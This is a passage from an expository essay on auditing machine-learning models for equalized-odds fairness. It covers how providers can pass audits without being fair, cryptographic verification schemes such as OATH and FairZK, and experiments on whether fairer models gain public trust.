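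A model like this can pass an equalized-odds test perfectly. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 patients in each of two groups are seriously ill. In group A, all 500 have high costs, but in group B only 300 do, because the other 200 cannot get to a doctor. If a model selects exactly the high-cost patients and the tester uses cost as the outcome, the true positive rate is 100 per cent and the false positive rate is zero in both groups. If the tester uses illness instead, the true positive rate is 100 per cent in group A but only 60 per cent in group B. Predicting cost more accurately cannot close this gap, because the model already predicts cost without error.

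Arrest records can distort tests of risk scores like COMPAS in the same way. Buyl and De Bie (2022) point out in *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* that choosing the stand-in gives an organization considerable power over the result.

### Groups within groups

A model can treat broad groups equally and still treat some of their members badly. The table shows true positive rates for an invented lender with 250 creditworthy applicants in each combination of group and sex.

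| | Men | Women | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Group B | 50% | 90% | 70% |
| Everyone | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The lender satisfies equal opportunity by group and by sex, but it refuses half of the creditworthy women in group A and half of the creditworthy men in group B, five times the rate for other creditworthy applicants. Michael Kearns and colleagues named this "fairness gerrymandering" in 2018.

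Testing every combination of characteristics would help, but the number of combinations grows very quickly. Ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 subgroups, so even a lender with 10,000 creditworthy applicants would have fewer than ten in the average subgroup. Kearns and colleagues looked for ways to find badly treated subgroups without checking each one, and proved that the search is computationally hard in the worst case.

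Dividing people into finer groups can also make an apparent bias disappear. Buyl and De Bie cite the University of California, Berkeley, which in 1973 accepted 44 per cent of male applicants and 35 per cent of female applicants. Within most of the departments they show, women had the higher acceptance rate, but women had applied more often to departments that rejected most of their applicants. These figures are acceptance rates, but a gap in error rates can also shrink or reverse when a tester divides people differently.

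Organizations also tend to test only for biases that somebody has already thought of. Buyl and De Bie quote a technology worker from an earlier interview study: "you'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online".

### How many people a test needs

Even with the right groups and outcomes, a test on a sample gives only an estimate of the real gap. For true positive rates, the 95 per cent margin of error is approximately

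1.96 × √(TPR(A) × (1 − TPR(A)) / n(A) + TPR(B) × (1 − TPR(B)) / n(B))

where n is the number of truly positive people that the tester has in each group. If both rates are about 0.7, the margins are as follows:

| Truly positive people in group A | Truly positive people in group B | Margin on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 13 points |
| 10,000 | 100 | 9 points |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 4 points |
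| 16,000 | 16,000 | 1 point |

The smaller group largely determines the margin of error, so collecting more data on the larger group soon stops helping. With 100 people in each group whose true label is positive, a measured gap of zero is compatible with a real gap of up to 13 percentage points.

A small test can therefore miss a serious problem. Before its correction, the invented lender approved 80 per cent of creditworthy applicants in group A and 70 per cent in group B. An auditor who checked 100 creditworthy people from each group would find a statistically significant difference less than four times in ten, and so would pass this lender more often than not if "no significant difference" counted as a pass.

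In *From Fragile to Certified*, researchers trained one model on each of eight real datasets, then measured each model's fairness on 10,000 random samples of 1,000 records. The results varied widely across samples, particularly for a dataset of home equity credit applications. Each model stayed the same throughout, so all of the variation came from the choice of records.

### How a provider can pass without being fair

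The provider usually decides what to test, so it has several ways to pass, the simplest of which is to choose a favorable metric. The invented lender's uncorrected model approves 45 per cent of each group, so the lender could report perfect demographic parity without changing anything. Buyl and De Bie describe a similar practice as "ethics-shopping", in which companies prefer interpretations of fairness that suit their existing goals. A provider can also merge groups until a gap disappears, as the table by group and sex shows.

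A lender can also pass the test by choosing which records to include. Suppose it leaves out 63 creditworthy people in group B whom it refused, and 56 defaulters in group B whom it approved. Group B's measured approval rates then become 80 per cent for creditworthy people and 10 per cent for defaulters, the same as group A's. The lender has passed an equalized-odds test by dropping 6 per cent of its 2,000 records.

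It could get a similar result without deleting anything by repeating the test. If each test uses 100 creditworthy people per group, the lender's real gap of 10 points has about a 7 per cent chance of appearing as less than two points. With 20 independent samples, the chance that at least one shows a gap that small is about three in four. If a provider publishes only its best result, every number in it may still be accurate.

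A provider can also show the auditor one model and use another for customers. The invented lender earns 600 units with its original model and 500 with the corrected one, so it has a financial reason to switch back after an audit. An auditor who sees only a finished report would detect none of this. The auditor needs a way to check the records and the model, and to confirm that customers' decisions come from that model.

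### Audits with data and audits by queries

An auditor with full access to the model and its data can check the most. They can recalculate every error rate, try other groups and outcomes, and look for features that stand in for race. Only this kind of audit could show which of Hardt and colleagues' two lenders is profiling its applicants, and even then the auditor would need to understand the features.

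Providers have reasons to refuse such access. The model may be a trade secret, and privacy law may protect the records. The auditor also needs people's protected attributes, and Buyl and De Bie note that people often hesitate to disclose them. Public bodies may be more open than companies. Lighthouse Reports could compare several measures of fairness in Amsterdam because it had the city's own results.

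An auditor without this access can still submit cases and observe the decisions. Pairs of applications that differ only in race or sex can reveal whether the model uses that attribute directly. Imana and colleagues ran a similar test with paired advertisements on Facebook.

An auditor cannot measure error rates through queries alone. To measure a true positive rate, the auditor also needs cases with known outcomes that resemble the provider's real applicants, and thousands of them for a small margin of error. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury et al., 2024) adds that such audits can leak details of a confidential model and cannot guarantee that every customer gets the same model. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) warns that a company can dismiss any bias an auditor finds as an overlooked bug, because the auditor cannot see what caused it.

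### Proofs about a hidden model

Cryptographers have tried to give auditors some of the benefits of full access while keeping the model secret. Their systems usually begin with a commitment, a string of characters that the provider calculates from the model and gives to the auditor. The string does not reveal the model, but it would no longer match if the provider changed the model. The provider then produces a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the auditor that a calculation on the committed model gave a certain result without revealing anything else about the model. A provider that cheats has a negligible chance of producing a valid proof.

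OATH applies this to group-specific thresholds. The provider commits to a model and a set of labeled records, then fits a threshold for each group on its own computers by looking for a point where the groups' ROC curves cross. This is simpler than Hardt and colleagues' full method. The provider then proves that the gap between groups on those records is below a public limit. The gap can be measured by demographic parity, equalized odds or several other metrics. The proof is fairly quick because it checks only the resulting decisions, without repeating the training or the search for thresholds.

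A provider could still have chosen flattering records, or could use a different model afterwards, so OATH continues to check once the model is in use. Each customer signs their application and the provider signs its answer. The customer then sends the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of both, which reveals neither. Later, the provider has to prove that the gap across all these applications is below the limit. The auditor also picks a number of applications, ν, at random from each group. For each one, the provider must prove that the committed model produced the answer and that the record matches the customer's fingerprint. If cheating has changed the measured gap by ε, the auditor detects it with a probability of at least

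1 − (1 − ε/2)^ν

With 3,800 checks per group, a provider that hides one percentage point of unfairness goes undetected less than once in 100 million audits. A provider that hides a quarter of a point goes undetected in just under 1 per cent of audits.

In tests on a laptop with a simple model, certifying 45,222 census records took about two and a half minutes. Each customer's application took about a quarter of a second, and the final audit took 83 minutes. Larger models take far longer. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) estimates that OATH would need about four days for a neural network with 62,000 parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

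The check on customers' applications works well for demographic parity, but equalized odds also depends on the outcomes of refused applicants, which nobody observed. A cryptographic proof can show that the provider used its records correctly, but it cannot supply those missing outcomes.

Franzese and colleagues also assume that customers state their details truthfully, that nobody creates fake customers, and that providers, customers and auditors do not collude. They argue that severe legal penalties deter collusion between companies and regulators. This argument seems reasonable for a government regulator, but less so for an auditor that the provider chooses and pays.

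### Checks that anyone can repeat

OATH convinces one auditor, while *Verifiable Fairness* (Toreini, Mehrnezhad and Van Moorsel, 2023) presents Fairness as a Service, a system that lets any member of the public with the technical skill check the calculation. Each person's record consists of three yes-or-no facts: whether they belong to the protected group, whether their true outcome was positive and whether the model predicted a positive outcome. The provider encrypts each person's combination of answers, one of eight possible, and an auditing service posts the encrypted data on a public website.

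The encryption lets people add up the records without reading them. Each combination has its own number, and the numbers are so far apart that the total across all records shows how many people are in each combination. For example, one combination might count as 1, the next as 10,000 and the next as 100,000,000. A total of 300,020,005 would then mean five people in the first combination, two in the second and three in the third. When someone combines all the records, the individual encryption keys cancel out and only this total is left.

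The eight counts are enough to calculate equalized odds. However, Toreini and colleagues' formulas for error rates divide by the total number of records instead of by the number of truly positive or truly negative people in the group. If one group had 900 truly positive people and another had 100, and the model approved 70 per cent of each, the published formula would make the first group's rate look nine times the second's. Anyone can redo the division correctly because the counts are public, which is a good argument for publishing them.

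Processing 3,166 medical records took about 15 hours on a laptop. Nearly 13 of those hours were preparation that the provider can do before training the model. Verification took two and a half hours.

The main weakness is that the provider supplies all three facts about each person. Toreini and colleagues assume that it does this honestly, and suggest that an independent party could supply the true outcomes instead. Without such a party, the lender that dropped 6 per cent of its records would pass, and the public could verify only that it had added up the remaining records correctly.

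### Certificates for one person or for a whole population

FairProof gives each customer their own certificate of individual fairness, measured with a distance that ignores protected attributes. The certificate gives a radius around the customer's other features, such as income and savings. The model would make the same decision for anyone within that radius, whatever their race or sex. The reported radius is a conservative estimate, so the real one may be larger but not smaller.

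Such a certificate might well be useful to a refused applicant, but it doesn't measure error rates. It also conflicts with equalized-odds post-processing. If an applicant's score falls between two groups' thresholds, changing only their group would change the decision, so by this definition their radius is zero. A model that never uses race directly but relies heavily on postal codes could get a much better certificate, because postal code counts as an ordinary feature in the distance.

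On a German credit dataset, producing a certificate took an average of 1.17 minutes per person. Yadav and colleagues tested only very small networks, with two hidden layers of two to eight units each. They acknowledge that the method may be impractical for very large models.

FairZK is much faster because it doesn't test individual cases. It combines the hidden model's weights with aggregate figures about the population, such as the difference between the groups' average incomes and how much incomes vary within each group. It then proves an upper limit on the gap between the groups' average scores. Zhang and colleagues produced a proof for a network with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. The method is designed for demographic parity, but they explain how to extend it to equal opportunity by using separate figures for people with a positive outcome.

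Two groups with similar average scores can still be approved at very different rates. Suppose everyone in one group scores 0.5, while half of a second group scores 0.2 and half scores 0.8. Both averages are 0.5, but a threshold of 0.6 approves nobody in the first group and half of the second. The proof also covers only the model, not any group-specific thresholds a deployer adds later. The aggregate figures must describe the people who apply. Zhang and colleagues suggest using census statistics, but a bank's applicants may differ considerably from the general population.

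| System | What the provider can prove | Computing time in published tests | What others must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| OATH | The gap is below a limit, on chosen records and on customers' applications | 83 minutes to audit a simple model | True outcomes, customers' stated details, no collusion |
| Fairness as a Service | The published totals match the encrypted records | 15 hours for 3,166 records | Outcomes, groups and predictions |
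| FairProof | One person's decision stays the same within a stated radius, whatever their group | 1.17 minutes per person for very small networks | The choice of features and distance |
| FairZK | The gap in average scores is below a ceiling | 343 seconds for 47 million parameters | The match between aggregate figures and real applicants |

None of these proofs would have revealed that the health algorithm used cost as a stand-in for need. They can show that a provider calculated a metric honestly, but someone still has to judge whether it was the right metric.

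### When the model or the population changes

A commitment covers one version of a model, so a provider that retrains the model, even slightly, has to make a new commitment and repeat the proof. A proof that takes six minutes, like FairZK's, could accompany every update. Repeating the Fairness as a Service procedure would take most of a day, though the provider could do the preparation in advance.

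Applying an earlier test result to a retrained model would be risky. In a second experiment, *From Fragile to Certified* retrained each model 10,000 times, each time on a new sample of 1,000 records, and measured its fairness. The results again varied widely, although the type of model and the source of the data stayed the same. A vendor's statement that an update uses "the same method" as an approved version is therefore weak evidence that the update is equally fair.

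The population may also change while the model stays the same. *From Fragile to Certified* proposes a certificate that states the largest gap that could arise if people's features shifted by a limited amount. In the simplest version, nobody's features can move further than a distance δ. Decisions can then change only for people within δ of the model's cut-off, which gives the following ceiling for true positive rates:

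worst-case gap ≤ measured gap + (share of applicants within δ of the cut-off) / (share of applicants who are truly positive members of the smaller group)

Suppose a lender measures a gap of two percentage points, and 1 per cent of its applicants are within δ of the cut-off. If creditworthy members of the smaller group make up 25 per cent of applicants, the lender can certify that the gap is at most 2 + 4 = 6 points. If they make up only 5 per cent, it can certify only that the gap is at most 2 + 20 = 22 points, because the people within δ of the cut-off might all be creditworthy members of the smaller group, and would then be a fifth of those members. Fairness is therefore hardest to certify for small minorities, for whom it is also hardest to measure.

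The researchers tested a related version, which limits how far features move on average, on 10,000 models, each trained on 1,000 home equity credit applications. The worst-case figure was usually higher than the model's gap on the full dataset, as a safe ceiling should be. The paper also proves that, with enough records, the figure exceeds the gap in the population the sample came from with high probability.

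The certificate assumes that the recorded outcomes and groups are correct and that base rates do not change, so it may not hold in a recession. The mathematics does not determine how large δ should be, so a provider could choose a small one to get a reassuring certificate. The theory also assumes a model that always gives the same answer to the same case. It therefore does not directly cover an equalized-odds correction that makes some decisions at random.

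## Do people trust a model more when it has been made fairer?

People usually say they trust an algorithm more when they believe it treats groups alike, but it is less clear whether they rely on it more when making decisions. Trust here means a person's willingness to rely on a system that could harm them if it fails. Most researchers ask people to rate their trust on a scale, while a few observe how far people change their decisions to follow a model's advice. None of the experiments below used a model corrected by post-processing, so they provide only indirect evidence about equalized odds.

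### Stated trust

The most direct evidence linking fairness to stated trust comes from a small experiment on recruitment. In *Understanding Relations Between Perception of Fairness and Trust in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Zhou, Verma and colleagues (2021) asked 20 participants, mostly university students, to imagine they were recruiters using software to shortlist applicants. Each participant saw 22 shortlists, in which the gap between men's and women's chances of being shortlisted ranged from 0 to 100 percentage points in steps of ten. After each shortlist, participants rated how fairly the software treated men and women and answered six questions about their trust in it.

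Both ratings rose as the gap shrank. Trust was significantly higher with no gap than with a 70-point gap, for example, but it did not differ significantly among gaps of 0, 10, 20 and 30 points. Many real corrections operate in this range, as did the invented lender's, which closed 10-point gaps in its error rates. Participants may have had good reason to ignore small gaps, since the shortlists were short. In one task with a 20-point gap, the software chose three of five men and four of five women, so choosing one more man would have closed the gap.

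The study's design probably makes the link look stronger than it is. Every participant saw every size of gap and could easily have guessed what the researchers were interested in. Zhou and colleagues also rescaled each person's answers so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1, which hides whether trust moved a lot or only slightly. They analyzed the 440 sets of answers as independent, although only 20 people gave them.

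The participants were also judging demographic parity, because they saw how many men and women the software shortlisted but not how many were qualified. The invented lender's original model approved 45 per cent of each group, so it would have looked fair to them.

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, measured trust with a much larger sample of 1,193 people in the United States. Of these, 598 read about an algorithm that recommended whom to interview for a job, and 595 read about one that recommended whom to release on bail. Each participant saw one of four descriptions:

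- The algorithm was equally likely to recommend people whatever their demographic group.
- Among similar people, it was more likely to recommend members of groups that had suffered discrimination in the past.
- Among similar people, it was more likely to recommend members of historically favored groups.
- The description gave no information about how it treated groups.

Participants then rated their trust from 0 ("no trust at all") to 6 ("extreme trust"). In both studies, they trusted the algorithm that treated everyone alike more than either algorithm that favored a group. After setting aside the other factors in the analysis, the description accounted for about 14 per cent of the variation in trust in the hiring study and 16 per cent in the bail study, which is a large effect for a few sentences of text.

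The comparison with the fourth description is better evidence of whether a company gains trust by announcing that its model is fair. In the bail study, people trusted the equal-treatment algorithm more than the one they knew nothing about. In the hiring study, they rated it as fairer and supported it more, but Lima and colleagues report no significant gain in trust. Learning that a hiring algorithm favored privileged groups reduced trust. So in hiring, people may already assume roughly equal treatment, and a company that confirms it may gain little trust.

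Results from different experiments are also hard to compare. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 39 studies of how people judge the fairness of algorithms and found that researchers defined and measured fairness in many ways. Nearly all the studies came from Western democracies, 23 of them from the United States.

### Would people see group thresholds as equal treatment?

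Lima and colleagues called an algorithm "fair" if it treated similar people the same whatever their group. They did not test equalized odds, which is a different criterion. A lender that satisfies equalized odds by using group-specific thresholds could truthfully tell applicants that creditworthy people have the same chance of a loan in every group, which resembles the description that participants trusted most. But it would also have to admit that two people with the same score may get different decisions because they belong to different groups. That resembles the two descriptions that participants trusted less, and Lima and colleagues mention separate thresholds for marginalized groups as one way to build an algorithm that favors those groups.

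If people focus on the thresholds, their reactions are likely to differ. In the hiring study, the more liberal participants were, the more they trusted the algorithm that favored marginalized groups. Political views made no difference to trust in the equal-treatment algorithm. In the bail study, the significant difference was by race. Participants who were not white trusted the algorithm that favored marginalized groups more than white participants did, while the two groups trusted the other algorithms about equally. Both effects were small, each accounting for about 2 per cent of the variation in trust. Gender made no significant difference in either study.

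Lima and colleagues suggest that people disagree because they have different ideas about who is marginalized. They left the groups unnamed and asked participants which ones came to mind. About 82 per cent mentioned racial minorities, but liberals were more likely to do so than conservatives. In the bail study, white participants were less likely than other participants to mention them.

Some participants first read two paragraphs about past and present discrimination in hiring or bail decisions, but this had no significant effect on their views of any of the algorithms. A lender that uses two thresholds therefore probably won't gain much trust from sceptical customers by describing historical injustice in general terms. Explaining the model's own errors might work better, but the study did not test this.

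Some corrections are also poorly described as favoring marginalized groups. The hypothetical lender's correction canceled approvals in group A at random without helping anyone in group B. Nobody knows how supporters of affirmative measures would react to such a rule.

### Which errors people want to equalize

People prefer different fairness criteria for different decisions, according to several earlier studies summarized by Lima and colleagues. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred to equalize both true and false positive rates, as equalized odds requires, when an algorithm predicted child maltreatment. Galen Harrison and colleagues found a preference for equal false positive rates in bail decisions, where a false positive can mean jail for someone who would not have reoffended. In lending, participants preferred decisions that considered how likely each applicant was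 to repay.

These studies give equalized odds some popular support, particularly in decisions where both kinds of mistake are serious. But people may choose equality in the abstract and change their minds when they learn more about the groups. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, tested this with a hypothetical system for predicting cancer in two races, called A and B. In one question, a model trained only on race A was 88 per cent accurate, and a model trained only on race B was 78 per cent accurate. Participants rated the fairness of three possible final systems from 1 to 7:

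| System | Accuracy for race A | Accuracy for race B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal, at the higher level | 88% | 88% |
| Equal, at the average | 83% | 83% |
| Unequal | 88% | 78% |

Each participant answered 28 such questions, which varied the accuracy of the separate models and the amount of training data for each race. When the separate models were equally accurate, participants rated the equal systems as fairer. When they had no information about the separate models, they preferred equality at the higher level. But when one separate model was ten points more accurate than the other, they rated the unequal system highest on average. It scored significantly above equality at the average and usually above equality at the higher level, though the second difference was less certain.

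Participants preferred accuracies of 88 per cent for race A and 78 per cent for race B to 88 per cent for both, which is surprising because the equal system is better for race B and no worse for race A. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants took the separate models' accuracy as a starting point and judged the final system by how far it departed from that. Some may also have doubted that a combined system could do so much better for race B.

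Participants' ratings depended on why the gap existed. When race A had both more training data and a more accurate model, they did not rate the unequal system significantly above the others. The lack of data for race B could explain the gap, and developers could address it. When race A had more data but a less accurate model, participants rated the unequal system more favorably, presumably because cancer then seemed harder to predict in race A. Many people apparently share the intuition behind Corbett-Davies and Goel's objection that a gap in error rates need not be unfair if the groups really differ.

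Tong and colleagues did not include an option that lowered the better-served group's accuracy to the other group's 78 per cent. That option would have most closely matched the invented lender's correction, which lowered group A's accuracy to group B's. Participants already disliked equal accuracy at the average, so they would probably have liked this option less.

The study has clear limits as a guide to public opinion. Of the 380 people who began the survey, 186 did not finish and others failed quality checks, which left 85. The researchers recruited through computer science mailing lists, graduate dormitories and data science groups, and 52 of the 85 rated their own knowledge of machine learning above the midpoint of the scale. The researchers also asked about fairness rather than trust, and about overall accuracy rather than the two error rates. Tong and colleagues warn that enforcing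 equality against people's intuitions could undermine trust. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

### People's own results matter more

Most people who deal with a lender or an employer find out whether they got the loan or the job, but never see a table of error rates. *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Wang, Harper and Zhu, 2020) compared the effects of these two kinds of information on 579 workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers read that the site was trying out an algorithm to award its "Master" qualification, which gives access to better-paid work. They submitted their worker IDs and were told whether they had passed. The researchers had assigned the results at random, and explained this to the workers afterwards.

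Before getting their result, participants saw the algorithm's error rates by sex, age and race. Half saw nearly equal rates, such as 6.4 per cent for men and 6.3 per cent for women. The other half saw large differences, such as 2.6 per cent for men and 10.7 per cent for women. Everyone had to answer questions about the description correctly before continuing.

Participants who failed rated the algorithm's fairness 1.03 points lower on a seven-point scale than those who passed. Those who saw unequal error rates rated it only 0.40 points lower than those who saw equal ones. Someone who passed under the biased algorithm would therefore be expected to rate it about 0.6 points higher than someone who failed under the unbiased one. If people reacted to loans as they did to the qualification, the invented lender's 71 applicants in group A who lose their approvals would rate the corrected model about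 0.6 points lower than the original, even knowing that the correction had equalized the error rates.

The effect of unequal error rates also depended on who had built the algorithm. In the version of the scenario with hand-coded rules, little public information and no human review, they lowered the rating by about 1.07 points when an outside company had supplied the algorithm, but by only 0.10 points when the site's own computer scientists had built it. Post-processing mainly appeals to organizations that bought their model from someone else. Their customers may be especially quick to condemn a bias, so these organizations may have more to gain from correcting one.

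Publishing more about the algorithm had no significant effect on its own, but it increased the drop in perceived fairness caused by unequal error rates by about half a point. Disclosing how a model works may therefore make an uncorrected bias more damaging to an organization's reputation. Wang and colleagues measured perceived fairness, not trust, so their results can't be used to estimate how many people would refuse to use the system. The results do suggest that satisfaction surveys are a poor test of a correction, because the responses will partly reflect who got a favorable decision.

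### Feeling that one understands

People can trust a model because of its error rates only if they understand what the rates mean. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, tested this with FairAware, a dashboard that shows how an algorithm for suggesting job vacancies treats different groups. The 70 participants, half of them human resources employees and half job seekers, took a tutorial, used the dashboard for about 17 minutes on average, and answered questions about it before and after. Six of the nine questions required written answers, which made guessing harder.

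Participants did poorly, with a median score of 40 per cent before using the dashboard and 43 per cent afterwards. How well people thought they understood it was only weakly correlated with their scores (0.26, where 1 would mean that the two measures ranked participants in exactly the same order). Those who said they were already familiar with fairness metrics felt more confident (a correlation of 0.51), but their familiarity was not significantly related to their scores. Human resources employees did no better than job seekers.

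Most participants could still find a problem when asked to pick a characteristic and identify the most disadvantaged group. Of the 70, 42 answered correctly, 14 gave unclear answers, often naming the characteristic ("gender") instead of the group, and 14 were wrong. Success depended on how long people spent on the task, not on how well they understood the metrics. The dashboard displayed the worst-treated groups prominently, so users could point to one without knowing what the numbers measured.

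Even specialists can make mistakes when interpreting fairness metrics. Verheyden and colleagues define the "impact ratio" as a group's rate of suggestions divided by the rate for the most privileged group, the same comparison as in the four-fifths guideline. A high ratio is a good sign by that definition, but they later give an example of a misunderstanding in which someone believes that a high ratio means the algorithm is fair.

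FairAware did not include equalized odds, which may be harder to grasp than the four metrics it did include. Users would have to compare two rates and remember that each covers only people with a particular true outcome. Verheyden and colleagues recommend building short comprehension questions into such tools. That would help an employer's own reviewers, but a bank seems unlikely to quiz every loan applicant, so most applicants would have to rely on someone else to interpret equalized odds.

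### What people do with a fairer model

Only two of these experiments measured reliance by observing decisions. In Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues' *Trust in Fair Algorithms*, a pilot study from December 2023, 103 participants estimated how likely ten people from American census records were to be employed. They made a first estimate, saw a model's prediction, and could then revise their answer. The researchers measured reliance as

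weight on advice = |revised estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

and capped the result at 1. Someone who starts at 40 per cent, sees a prediction of 80 and moves to 60 has a weight of 0.5.

Participants in the experiment saw one of two models. Both were trained with the same method, but one had an added penalty that made its accuracy nearly equal for men and women. Participants saw a chart of their model's accuracy for each sex, and at first they gave the fairer model more weight on average (0.52 compared with 0.48). When they then learned the sex of the person in each record and could revise their answer again, they gave the fairer model less weight than the other (0.41 compared with 0.45). Neither difference was significant at the 5 per cent level, and Cerrato and colleagues describe their conclusions as provisional.

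The models' accuracy makes even the first result less encouraging than it sounds:

| Model | Accuracy for men | Accuracy for women |
|---|---|---|
| Fairer | 79.4% | 79.2% |
| Less fair | 82.0% | 79.2% |

The fairer model was no more accurate for women and less accurate for men, another case of leveling down. If participants did rely on it more, its equal performance for both sexes led them to follow worse advice.

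A much larger experiment found no difference in reliance. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Germany and Italy. Each participant chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs, and earned money according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed in an earlier task. About a third worked without AI, another third got recommendations from a "generic" system that took gender and nationality into account, and the rest got them from a "fair" system that did not.

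The researchers told participants that relying on the generic system might lead them to discriminate and relying on the fair one would prevent it. This made no difference to how closely they followed the advice. Even when either system graded one applicant two points higher than the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the recommendations.

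A fairer model can improve some decisions without gaining any extra trust from the people who use it. Participants favored women when they chose without AI. This preference disappeared with the fair system, but participants discriminated against women when they used the generic system, which strongly favored men. The fair system did not reduce bias by nationality, and participants continued to favor applicants from their own country.

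Gaudeul and colleagues first tried IBM's AIF360 toolkit but could not get satisfactory results for gender and nationality at the same time, so they removed both from the model's inputs. The fair banking model was also less accurate than the generic one (84.5 per cent compared with 91.7 per cent). Participants' equal reliance on the two models therefore does not show precisely how much they cared about fairness.

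The table compares the experiments by the kind of fairness they varied and what they measured.

| Experiment | Participants | What made the algorithm "fair" | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 20 | Equal shortlisting rates | Stated trust and perceived fairness |
| Lima and colleagues | 1,193 | A description of equal treatment | Stated trust and perceived fairness |
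| Wang and colleagues | 579 | A table of nearly equal error rates | Perceived fairness |
| Tong and colleagues | 85 | Equal accuracy in a hypothetical system | Perceived fairness |
| Cerrato and colleagues | 103 | A penalty during training | Reliance |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | 1,411 | Gender and nationality left out | Reliance |

A direct test of equalized-odds post-processing would compare how much people trust the same model's advice before and after the correction. Researchers would also have to tell some participants that the correction uses a different threshold for each group or changes some decisions at random. These features are the most likely to reduce trust, and a description that mentioned only equal error rates would leave them out.

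Researchers running such a test should also ask participants what they would use instead of the model. In three studies with 2,411 participants, Wang (2023) found that people wanted biased human decision makers to consult an unbiased AI, and typically preferred them to consult even a biased one, but wanted unbiased humans to avoid biased AI. Someone who distrusts a corrected model might still prefer it to a loan officer they distrust more.

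### What the polls asked

In June 2026, the Federation of American Scientists published an article headlined "Americans Would Trust AI More if Policies Ensuring Fairness Were Implemented". *Americans Would Trust AI More If Fairness Was Guaranteed* (2026) cites 2025 surveys by Pew Research Center and Edelman as evidence that people distrust AI and lack confidence in the institutions that manage it. This evidence is a reason to look for remedies, but it does not show that fairer models would increase trust.

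Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans whom they would rely on to read medical scans if AI were proven more accurate than humans. Only 3 per cent chose AI alone, 81 per cent wanted both AI and a human, and 14 per cent wanted only a human. The question did not mention fairness, but the answers suggest that good test results alone may not persuade people to rely on a model without a human involved. Weimer (2026), in *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It*, reports on an Economist/YouGov poll of 1,604 US citizens and writes that three-quarters of Americans consider AI incapable of making ethical decisions. Equal error rates may not reassure people who believe this.

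Pollsters also use "fairness" to mean different things. In Fathom's *AI Governance*, the questions closest to fairness concern equal access to AI, such as cheaper tools for schools and nonprofits, which 40 per cent of respondents called very important. These items ranked well below trust, but someone who cares little about subsidized software could still care a great deal about being wrongly refused a loan.

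An older survey came closer to the kind of fairness that equalized odds measures. Verasight's *Above all, Americans want government AI to be unbiased* reports that in September 2023, 31 per cent of 2,000 US adults chose lack of bias as the most important quality of AI in government decisions, while 27 per cent chose accuracy. The equalized-odds correction often trades some accuracy for more equal error rates, so the public seems fairly evenly divided on that trade-off. But respondents chose only their top priority, and a person could put lack of bias first and still distrust a system that had passed a test for it.

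## Do fairness tools count as trust mechanisms?

The experiments in the previous section measured whether people trust a fairer model more, not whether they should. A lender could win trust with a friendlier website without changing its error rates. If it equalized its error rates but told nobody, people would have no new reason to trust it. Researchers disagree about whether fairness tools build trust, partly because they use "trust" to describe different relationships.

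### Trust, trustworthiness and warranted trust

Much of the research on trust in AI borrows from a 1995 model of trust in workplaces by Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman. Toreini, Aitken and colleagues (2019) summarize it in *The relationship between trust in AI and trustworthy machine learning technologies*. People judge whether to trust someone by three qualities:

- Ability is competence in the particular area where the person needs help.
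- Benevolence is how far the other party seems to want to do that person good.
- Integrity is sticking to principles that the person accepts.

Graham Dietz and Deanne Den Hartog later added predictability. A customer may find a bank competent and predictable without believing it cares about them, so trust varies in degree and depends on what the customer relies on the bank to do.

Equalized-odds post-processing does not improve ability, benevolence, integrity and predictability all at once. The hypothetical lender's correction reduces its model's ability by making it less accurate for group A. The lender may look more benevolent, although the correction helps nobody in group B. Whether the correction shows integrity depends on whether the observer accepts different rules for different groups. Random decisions also make the model less predictable for individual applicants.

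Benevolence and integrity are odd qualities to look for in software. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi and Miller, 2020) defines trust in a model in terms of a contract, explicit or implied, that covers what people rely on the model to do. Someone trusts a model if they believe it can keep the contract and accept the risk that it will not. Trust therefore applies only when the person has something to lose. A model is trustworthy with respect to a particular contract if it can keep that contract.

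Trust is warranted if trustworthiness causes it. Jacovi and Miller give the example of a user who trusts a model because its interface looks good. A well-funded developer may produce both a good interface and an accurate model, so the user may never come to harm. But if the model became less accurate and the interface stayed the same, the user would trust it just as much, so the trust is unwarranted. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) also notes that trust can be appropriate without being warranted.

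Jacovi and Miller insist on stating the contract because people who deal with the same model face different risks. In their credit scoring example, a loan officer risks approving someone who defaults, while an applicant risks an undeserved refusal or higher interest rate. At the invented lender, the correction increases both risks in group A, where more of the approved applicants default and more of the creditworthy ones are refused. Creditworthy applicants in group B face the same risk as before.

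The corrected model comes closer to meeting a contract about groups, under which people with the same true outcome have the same chance of approval whichever group they belong to. A regulator or a civil rights organization may care a great deal about this contract, but individual applicants cannot tell from their own decisions whether the lender has kept it.

### What a trust mechanism would have to do

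A trust mechanism could make a system more trustworthy or give people evidence of how trustworthy it is. Post-processing does the first, but people need separate evidence to know that the system has improved. An error-rate test is closer to the second kind of mechanism, and fairness toolkits usually contain both. At the time of Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues' 2022 study, *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, IBM's AIF360 had more than 71 measures of bias and nine methods for reducing it.

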